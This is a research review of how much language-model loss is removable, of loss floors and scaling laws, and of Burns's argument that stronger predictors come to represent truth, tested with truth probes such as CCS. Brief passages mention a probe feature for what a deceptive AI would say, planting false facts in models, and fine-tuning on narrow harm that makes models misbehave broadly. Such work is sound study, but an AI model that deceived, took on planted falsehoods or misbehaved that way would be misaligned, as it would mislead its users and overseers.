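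Nobody knows p outside invented examples. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use a Swedish lake to illustrate the problem. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so even an ideal predictor would be unsure. The model's probabilities are spread out in both cases.

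A predictor can give accurate probabilities and still have learned almost nothing. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always assigns each token its overall frequency. Tokens that it gives a probability of 5 percent do come next 5 percent of the time. When the researchers applied a simple correction to the probabilities of 45 public models, the loss fell by less than 0.34 percent, so inaccurate confidence seems to explain very little of what these models get wrong.

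Both the world and the author contribute to both parts of the loss:

| What the text depends on | A better model could predict it | The text so far doesn't reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The year the Eiffel Tower opened | The winning lottery numbers in a news report |
| The author | A columnist's habit of writing "whilst" | Whether a novelist calls a new character Anna or Maria |

Whether something looks unpredictable also depends on the predictor's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the same object can look random to one observer and structured to another with more resources. If a list gives each product before its prime factors, the product determines the factors, but they look partly random to a model that can't factor it.

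### Estimates of the floor

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how unpredictable English is by having people guess an unfamiliar text one letter at a time. He used how well they guessed to calculate how much information each letter carries. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives his result as about 1 bit per character. Each character would carry 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent.

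Researchers now usually extrapolate from the losses of trained models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that became known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Both fractions shrink towards zero as the model and its training text grow, so E is the estimated loss that would remain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate it at 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits. That figure applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

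Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a newer estimate of the floor using web pages collected in August 2026, which the models probably hadn't seen in training. They measured loss per byte (in English, a byte is roughly one character). Their best estimate of the floor is 0.317 nats, and the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334 nats. By this estimate, better models could remove only about 5 percent of its loss. But floors between 0.260 and 0.352 nats fitted the data nearly as well. Floors above 0.334 nats can't be right, since DeepSeek's loss is already lower, but a floor of 0.260 nats would mean that better models could remove 22 percent of its loss.

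The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models of program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, and the Farseer formula gave one close to zero. The paper suggests that Farseer may be more accurate for models that read long contexts, because nearly every long stretch of code occurs only once in the data and so has only one continuation there. Even so, the programmer may have had a choice about what to write next.

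A fitted floor can also reflect the limits of a model rather than of the text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimated that, with unlimited context, the losses of four models would fall to between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character on C4, a collection of web pages. In tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Base already had a loss of about 0.60 bits per byte on pages from C4. The samples differed, though, and GLM may have trained on some of those pages, since C4 dates from 2019.

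| Text | Kind of estimate | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| Printed English | Shannon's guessing game | About 1 |
| Poetry | Fitted floor (*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*) | 1.20 |
| Stories from Reddit | Loss of Llama 3.3 70B (Zhong and colleagues) | About 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | Fitted floor (*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*) | 0.69 |
| Web pages from August 2026 | Loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | 0.48 |
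| Web pages from August 2026 | Fitted floor (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

Stories and poems seem to be less predictable than reference text, as one would expect if much of the floor comes from authors' free choices. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) argue in *Know Your Limits* that language must have a floor above zero because, at most points in a text, the writer could have continued in more than one way. Zhong and colleagues found that unpredictability rises from children's stories to other fiction to poetry. However, poetry may also be harder to predict because models have trained on less of it.

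Pooling the predictions of several models shows, without an estimate of the floor, that some loss is removable. If models trained separately on the same text disagree, their pooled prediction has a lower loss than their average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled three 9.7-billion-parameter models, which lowered the loss by 2.4 percent. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss 25 percent below the three models' average on the same collection of pages. Most of what the three models had failed to learn must therefore have been the same for all of them, so pooling couldn't reveal it.

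### What distant context adds

Text can also become more predictable as a model reads more of it. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured the losses of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters after contexts of different lengths. On C4, the loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, whereas Shannon had thought it would level off after about 100. On poetry, the loss seemed to level off.

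As the context grew, a growing share of tokens became almost certain. This accounted for about half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty, and the rest came from a gradual fall across the other tokens. The models also learned to use distant context more slowly than nearby context. In the one model the researchers trained themselves, the loss after short contexts came close to its final value early in training, while the loss after long contexts kept falling.

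Scheibner and colleagues discuss two explanations. Words may depend directly on other words thousands of characters earlier, as when an article repeats a name or a quotation. Or the whole document may depend on something hidden, such as its topic, which a model can estimate more precisely as it reads more. The author's beliefs could be a hidden cause too, but the experiment doesn't identify the causes.

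Repetition can make names much easier to predict. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) broke down the loss of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by part of speech. With little context, names were the hardest words to predict. The loss on most parts of speech stopped falling after 16 to 64 tokens of context, but the loss on names kept falling, and after 162 tokens names were easier to predict than common nouns. Once a novel has mentioned Heathcliff several times, a model can predict his name without knowing anything more about the world.

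### People do worse than small models

People understand what they read but are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the remaining loss may not depend mainly on understanding what a text is about. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from web pages and showed them the right answer after each guess. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26 and 32 percent.

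Some of the gap arose because people don't naturally divide text into tokens. It shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Models learn to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to pick the most likely one, so a second game tested people's probabilities. Participants saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one from a small model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers estimated from 1,640 such comparisons that people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

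People still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all of them. A predictor also benefits from predicting details that don't affect whether a text seems coherent. One passage in the second game, from a newspaper's website, had the words "Buy Photo" before and after a caption. Readers skip those words, but they count towards a model's loss as much as any others.

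A model can therefore predict text better than people do without understanding the subject better. But Shlegeris and colleagues also point out that predicting web text sometimes takes very broad knowledge, perhaps more than a person can remember. The overall scores don't show how much of the models' advantage comes from knowledge and how much from details like "Buy Photo".

### What facts about names cost a small model

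The database experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a better idea of how much knowing facts helps prediction. They tested how many facts their models remembered, and also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia articles held back from training. The models had 124 to 382 million parameters. Some had to remember facts such as Napoleon's date of birth, while others could look them up.

Access to the database lowered perplexity by 1.98 points on average, even though the models had to write their own queries and some lookups failed. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a drop from 15 to 13.02, for example, would lower the loss by 0.14 nats per token. With one marked fact for every 55 tokens, that is about 11 bits per fact.

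The measure leaves out the loss on the queries, which could make the database look more useful than it is. Zhao and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that includes the queries and leaves out the retrieved facts, and the models with the database did better by that measure too.

Facts about names clearly add a lot to the loss of small models trained only on Wikipedia. Larger models already know more of these facts, and most web pages probably contain fewer of them, so a database should reduce loss less for larger models or on web pages. The result also doesn't separate fact from belief, because the database contains what Wikipedia states. If an article gave the wrong birth year, looking up the same wrong year would help to predict it.

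### Loss by kind of word

Common words account for most of the loss, largely because they make up most of the text. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, broke down the loss of Pythia models by word frequency. The 2,500 most frequent words cover about three quarters of ordinary web text. They accounted for almost 70 percent of the loss in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and about 48 percent in a model with 160 million.

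That leaves only about 30 percent of the larger models' loss for rarer words, which include most names and technical terms. But common words can also depend on facts. In a report on a company's profits, for example, the choice between "rose" and "fell" depends on the accounts. The figures therefore limit how much of the loss can come from rare names, but not how much can come from facts in general.

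Comparing a larger model with a smaller one isolates loss that training can remove. Ahdritz and colleagues compared LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. The tokens that the smaller model was unsure about and the larger one was nearly certain about tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms. This was an impression from examples rather than a count.

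They also found that simple probes on the smaller model's activations could predict well whether a larger model would be confident. A model therefore seems to represent, at least partly, whether it is unsure because it lacks knowledge or because the text is unpredictable. The method can't identify knowledge that both models lack, because neither model is confident about tokens that depend on that knowledge.

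Reading times provide similar evidence. People generally read less expected words more slowly. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared reading times with the predictions of 17 models, the largest with 66 billion parameters. The larger models assigned names, other nouns and adjectives much higher probabilities than people's reading times suggested. Oh and Schuler think this is because the models had learned from far more text than anyone can read.

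Larger models don't predict every word better, though. *Paloma* (2023) found that a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters predicted some vocabulary items better than one with 7 billion.

All these breakdowns use models released in 2023 or earlier. Today's strongest base models have probably learned many of the names and dates that the older models missed, so what they still have to learn may differ.

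### World knowledge or wording

The comparison of LLaMA models and the database experiment support the view that the last improvements in prediction require knowledge of the world. The results on common words, fiction and human guessing suggest instead that the remaining loss comes from names, wording and authors' private choices.

The results on common words concern the whole loss. In a strong model, most of that loss is probably unpredictable, and training can't reward a model for reducing the unpredictable part. The LLaMA comparison concerns the loss that a better model removed, where knowledge seems to matter more. So even if most of the remaining loss comes from authors' choices, much of what a model can still learn may be factual.

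But most of this knowledge is probably of specific facts that authors seldom disagree about, such as who held an office or when a battle took place, so it doesn't show that training rewards a model for judging disputed claims correctly.

The reward for such judgments could be very small. Suppose the usual claim is false at one token in 2,000, which is the middle estimate, and knowing the truth as well as the common opinion saves 1 bit at each of those tokens. The average saving is 0.0005 bits per token. At 4.5 bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of about 2.2 bits per token. If the best estimate of the floor is right, about 0.11 bits of that loss are removable, and knowing the truth would account for about half a percent of the removable part.

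A small reduction in loss can still affect what a network learns. In the experiments on sequences of true and false pairs, a small network learned to check the first pair even when doing so lowered the loss on the last token by at most 0.011 bits, though that text contained little else to learn.

Researchers couldn't tell from the total loss whether a strong model had made such a gain, because the range of plausible loss floors is nearly 1,000 times wider than the assumed gain. They would have to measure the loss separately on tokens that depend on whether a disputed claim is true, such as a fact-checker's verdict or the result of a replication.

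## Whether better prediction moves models from belief towards fact

Judging disputed claims correctly may save a strong model very little loss, but Burns argued in 2022 that much better predictors will come to represent the truth anyway. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Current models may represent what a person would call true, and nothing closer to the truth than that.
2. A much stronger model will have worked out the answers to some questions that no person can answer. Suppose somebody gives it a list of such questions with their correct answers, followed by a new question of the same kind.
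3. A good predictor should expect the next answer to be correct too.
4. Whether an answer is correct therefore helps to predict text, so the model will represent it, much as models represent whether a review is positive.
5. The model will have only a few such "truth-like" features, so researchers can find them all and pick out the truth.

Burns put the chance that future models will represent the truth of statements beyond human knowledge at about 75 to 80 percent. Most of that depended on developers being able to easily get a model to do so with a suitable prompt or a change in training, so Burns was less confident that ordinary next-token prediction would be enough.

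### Whether any author knows more than people do

People wrote most of the training text, so a model might never predict that an author will correctly answer questions that people can't. Whether it does depends on how much probability it initially assigns to such an author. Suppose a text lists answers to yes/no questions, and the model can compute the correct answers but people can only guess. Each correct answer in the list then doubles the odds that the author is always right rather than guessing.

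If the odds that an author is always right rather than guessing start at one in a million, 20 correct answers make the two about equally likely, and the next answer has a 76 percent chance of being correct. After 30 correct answers, the author is about 1,000 times more likely to be always right than to be guessing. But if the model starts by giving an always-right author a probability of zero, no number of correct answers will raise it.

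Some training text gives a model a reason to reserve some probability for correct answers that people couldn't work out. Lists that give a product before its prime factors contain answers nobody could have given at a glance, and results sections report findings that experts failed to foresee. A model could learn from these that text is sometimes right about things people can't work out, or it could learn only that factor lists and results sections are reliable, which wouldn't help with other questions. Both lessons predict the training text equally well, so the loss doesn't favor either.

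A list of correct answers fits both an author who is always right and one who writes whatever the best-informed people would say. The two differ only where those people are wrong or have no view. Burns accepted that models probably track generally accurate authors in many settings, but expected tracking the truth itself to be rewarded on questions beyond human knowledge.

Even on easy questions, correct answers in the prompt don't guarantee a correct continuation. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo 3 base models 32 simple sums whose correct answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81 percent of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. It could evidently do the sums, but the prompt also fitted a simpler pattern, which the model sometimes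 continued instead.

### Whether a model has to judge each sentence

A model could have the knowledge to answer a question without representing, as it reads a sentence, whether that sentence is true. Burns raises this worry and compares such a model to MuZero, a game-playing program with superhuman concepts that have no connection to language.

Next-token prediction rewards judging whether a sentence is true only if the judgment helps to predict what follows, for example when someone is about to object. Judging also takes computation that the model could use for something else. A model that can divide 91 by 7 gains little from doing so every time 91 appears in an address.

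Another experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that models don't reliably use what they have inferred. They gave models 90 facts about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens of training onwards, the 32-billion-parameter model identified him about 90 percent of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20 and 95 percent from one saved version to the next.

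Some evidence suggests that models do judge whether sentences are true, at least their own. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers. The probes seemed to track what the model took to be true, which wasn't always correct, and their readings helped predict whether the model would take an answer back.

Even if a model judges whether a claim is true, a probe may not be able to detect that judgment. One reply to Burns gave the prediction better than even odds but questioned whether a probe could do this. A simple probe works only if the truth is easier to read from the activations than whatever answer gives the lowest loss. If people don't understand a claim, it is less clear why a model would represent its truth in a simple form.

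### How many truth-like features a model has

Burns's last step relies on methods like the label-free probe that Burns and colleagues had introduced, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns and colleagues take a set of questions and answer each one both "yes" and "no". They record the activations for both versions, then remove the average difference between the "yes" group and the "no" group, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe turns each version's activations into a probability that the answer is true, and training minimizes

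loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2 has a loss of 0.05 (0.01 + 0.04), while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 percent. CCS averaged 71 percent, 4 points more than asking the models directly.

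Truth meets these requirements, but so do many other properties. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that the probe could be a simple one.

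Restricting probes to single directions doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a model stores d facts in d separate dimensions, and negating a fact flips its sign. Each of the 2^d combinations of signs then gives a direction along which every statement and its negation get opposite values. With twenty facts, there are over a million such directions. A network has too few parameters to use nearly that many features separately, but CCS searches for directions that fit, whether or not the network uses them.

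Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model. They used film reviews and asked whether each was positive.

- When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly instead.
- When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and not whether the review was positive.
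- In a separate task about the topics of texts, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers on companies, even though she hadn't yet answered the question being tested.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the second experiment may only have detected whether two words matched. The third experiment is better evidence that a probe can find a character's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard method that ignores the consistency requirement made similar predictions to CCS. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The next most prominent difference could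 be something else.

A model that is good at playing roles might have hundreds of truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues point out that representing the beliefs associated with political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet. Burns expected a model to represent few of these consistently, because working out what Bill Gates thinks of every sentence, for example, would be of little use.

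Hundreds of features wouldn't defeat the argument by themselves. Picking one feature out of 500 takes about 9 bits of information, and Burns thought that even 10 might be manageable. Finding a source for those bits is harder. Burns suggests using questions on which people have no view. A feature for human opinion should then be near 50 percent, while one for the truth should be far from it. But a feature for what a confident crank would say could also pass this test. Burns discusses a similar problem with a feature for what a deceptive AI would say, and sketches a separate test for it.

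Ying and colleagues found more than one direction for truth. They trained a probe on all their kinds of truth, removed the direction it found, and repeated the process. At least the first five directions worked well across the different kinds. But these directions may carry the same information rather than five different views of what is true.

### Probes on errors and misconceptions

Models fine-tuned to answer differently for different characters provide some of the best evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while predicting a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe closed 75 percent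 of the gap between following Bob's answers and following the correct ones.

To predict some of Bob's answers, a model has to compute the correct answer. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. But to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only checks for words such as "not" and "never". The best probe closed 86 percent of the gap on that task, compared with 81 percent on addition. The models therefore represented the correct answer even where Bob's answers didn't depend on it.

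But the same models had learned to give Alice's correct answers, which may be why they kept computing those answers. CCS did much worse than the best probe, closing only 15 percent of the gap when it was trained on both characters' prompts without labels.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA to test real misconceptions. Probes trained on labeled answers scored 0.80 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. CCS scored 0.54 to 0.85, and methods based on the models' outputs scored 0.44 to 0.64. On three sets of ordinary questions, one model's outputs did about as well as a probe. We'd expect these results if models represented the facts separately from the misconceptions they repeat. But the scores of probes trained on TruthfulQA's labels could also come from superficial clues in the test's answers.

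The result is less clear for beliefs that people have since abandoned. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing model, falsehoods that the historical figures would have accepted scored 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning had barely changed the score for these falsehoods, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand. Facts that the figures would also have accepted scored 0.86. The intermediate score for the falsehoods could reflect how often authors once asserted them. They may also be harder to classify than the simple statements that define the scale.

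What a truth direction measures can also depend on the context and the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that early-layer probes trained on plain statements almost exactly reversed true and false on negated ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Early layers may only register that Paris and France are associated, which would lead a probe to classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths also scored only about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. These failures, like the reversals during long conversations about chakras, make it risky to treat any one direction as the model's representation of what is true.

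Most probes classify every statement as either true or false, but Burns's proposal needs a way to detect when people have no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. They tested it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the "neither" category, they invented statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

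Ordinary probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even after the researchers gave them a way to express uncertainty. The three-way probe did better. Its directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats a statement as false. But this probe could succeed by recognizing strange names. Questions beyond human knowledge would be a harder test because they may contain only familiar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that such labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned.

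### What changes in larger models

If Burns is right, truth should become easier to separate from common belief as models get better at prediction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. However, a direction for common belief could become more consistent in the same way.

The experiments by Wen and colleagues are more relevant because they include surprising truths and common misconceptions. Overall, larger models followed the deeper rule more often, but they still switched back to shallow patterns on harder tasks. Averaging several saved versions of a model reduced this switching but didn't eliminate it. Wen and colleagues suspect that circuits for general rules compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that formed early in training, and that the most recent training data may determine which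 dominate. In a small experiment with the list of sums, they stabilized the model's behavior by choosing which data it saw next. If the same is true of these questions about truth, whether a model follows fact or common belief depends on its training data as well as its size.

Other results suggest that larger models are no better at resisting falsehoods that the text supports. When Slocum and colleagues planted false facts, larger models believed them at least as deeply as smaller ones. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on examples of one narrow kind of harm, which can make a model misbehave in many other ways. False statements about historical atrocities moved 28% of the way towards true in a model with 70 billion parameters and 15% in one with 8 billion. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. At every model size in Krestnikov's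 main experiment, consistent false rules kept about half of the probability.

These experiments gave models text that strongly supported the falsehoods, so they don't test the situation Burns had in mind, where correct answers that people don't have would help predict the text. But they are evidence against the idea that a better predictor moves towards the facts whatever text it is given.

### Whether prediction can make truth the standard

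*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) objects on philosophical grounds that training on text prediction alone doesn't generally give a model beliefs, even if the model represents the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but other mental states are not. For example, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't.

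On their view, the internal states of a base model serve only to help predict the text, so the standard for them is how well they do that, not whether they are true. A true picture of the world will probably help, but there would be nothing wrong with a false and simpler one that predicts the text equally well. For example, a model trained only on driving directions within a city could represent the Earth as flat without predicting the directions any worse.

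Hofweber and colleagues allow that other models might have beliefs if developers reward truthful answers after the initial training, connect the model to a camera, or choose the training text because it is true. Text that is true by accident isn't enough. But they note that human feedback may reward only what the raters believe, and that a camera shows only how things appear.

One could object that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction rather than truth, yet people still have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues recognize that similar puzzles arise about human minds but leave them open.

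Their objection doesn't refute Burns, whose aim is practical. If a feature in a model reliably indicated which statements were true, people could use it whether or not it counted as a belief. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow likewise carry information about animals, even though the snow knows nothing. But the objection does reveal a gap in the argument, which is that training gives no reason to expect a true representation over a false one that predicts the text equally well.

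### Results that would count for each side

Most existing tests use claims already corrected in print. Plenty of web pages state that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, so a model can classify that claim correctly by learning what astronomers write. A better test would use questions that informed people had been wrong or undecided about until researchers settled them after the training data ended. It would compare base models of several sizes trained on the same text. As with Jayabahu's number game, the probe's training examples would also have to include cases where the truth differs from the expected answer.

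The results would support Burns if the probe identified the correct answers, was more accurate in larger models, and gave the same answers regardless of who was speaking in the prompt. They would be more convincing if a second feature that tracked human opinion on other questions stayed near 50 percent on questions where people had been undecided.

It would count against Burns if probes kept following informed opinion even in much better predictors. The strongest evidence against Burns would be a model that correctly forecasts new experiments when it completes a paper, but whose activations show no detectable difference between the correct claim and a false one when it reads them. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since a better probe might detect a difference.

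Finding many equally consistent features that disagreed with each other would undermine only Burns's last step, because one of the features might well track the truth, but nobody would know which.
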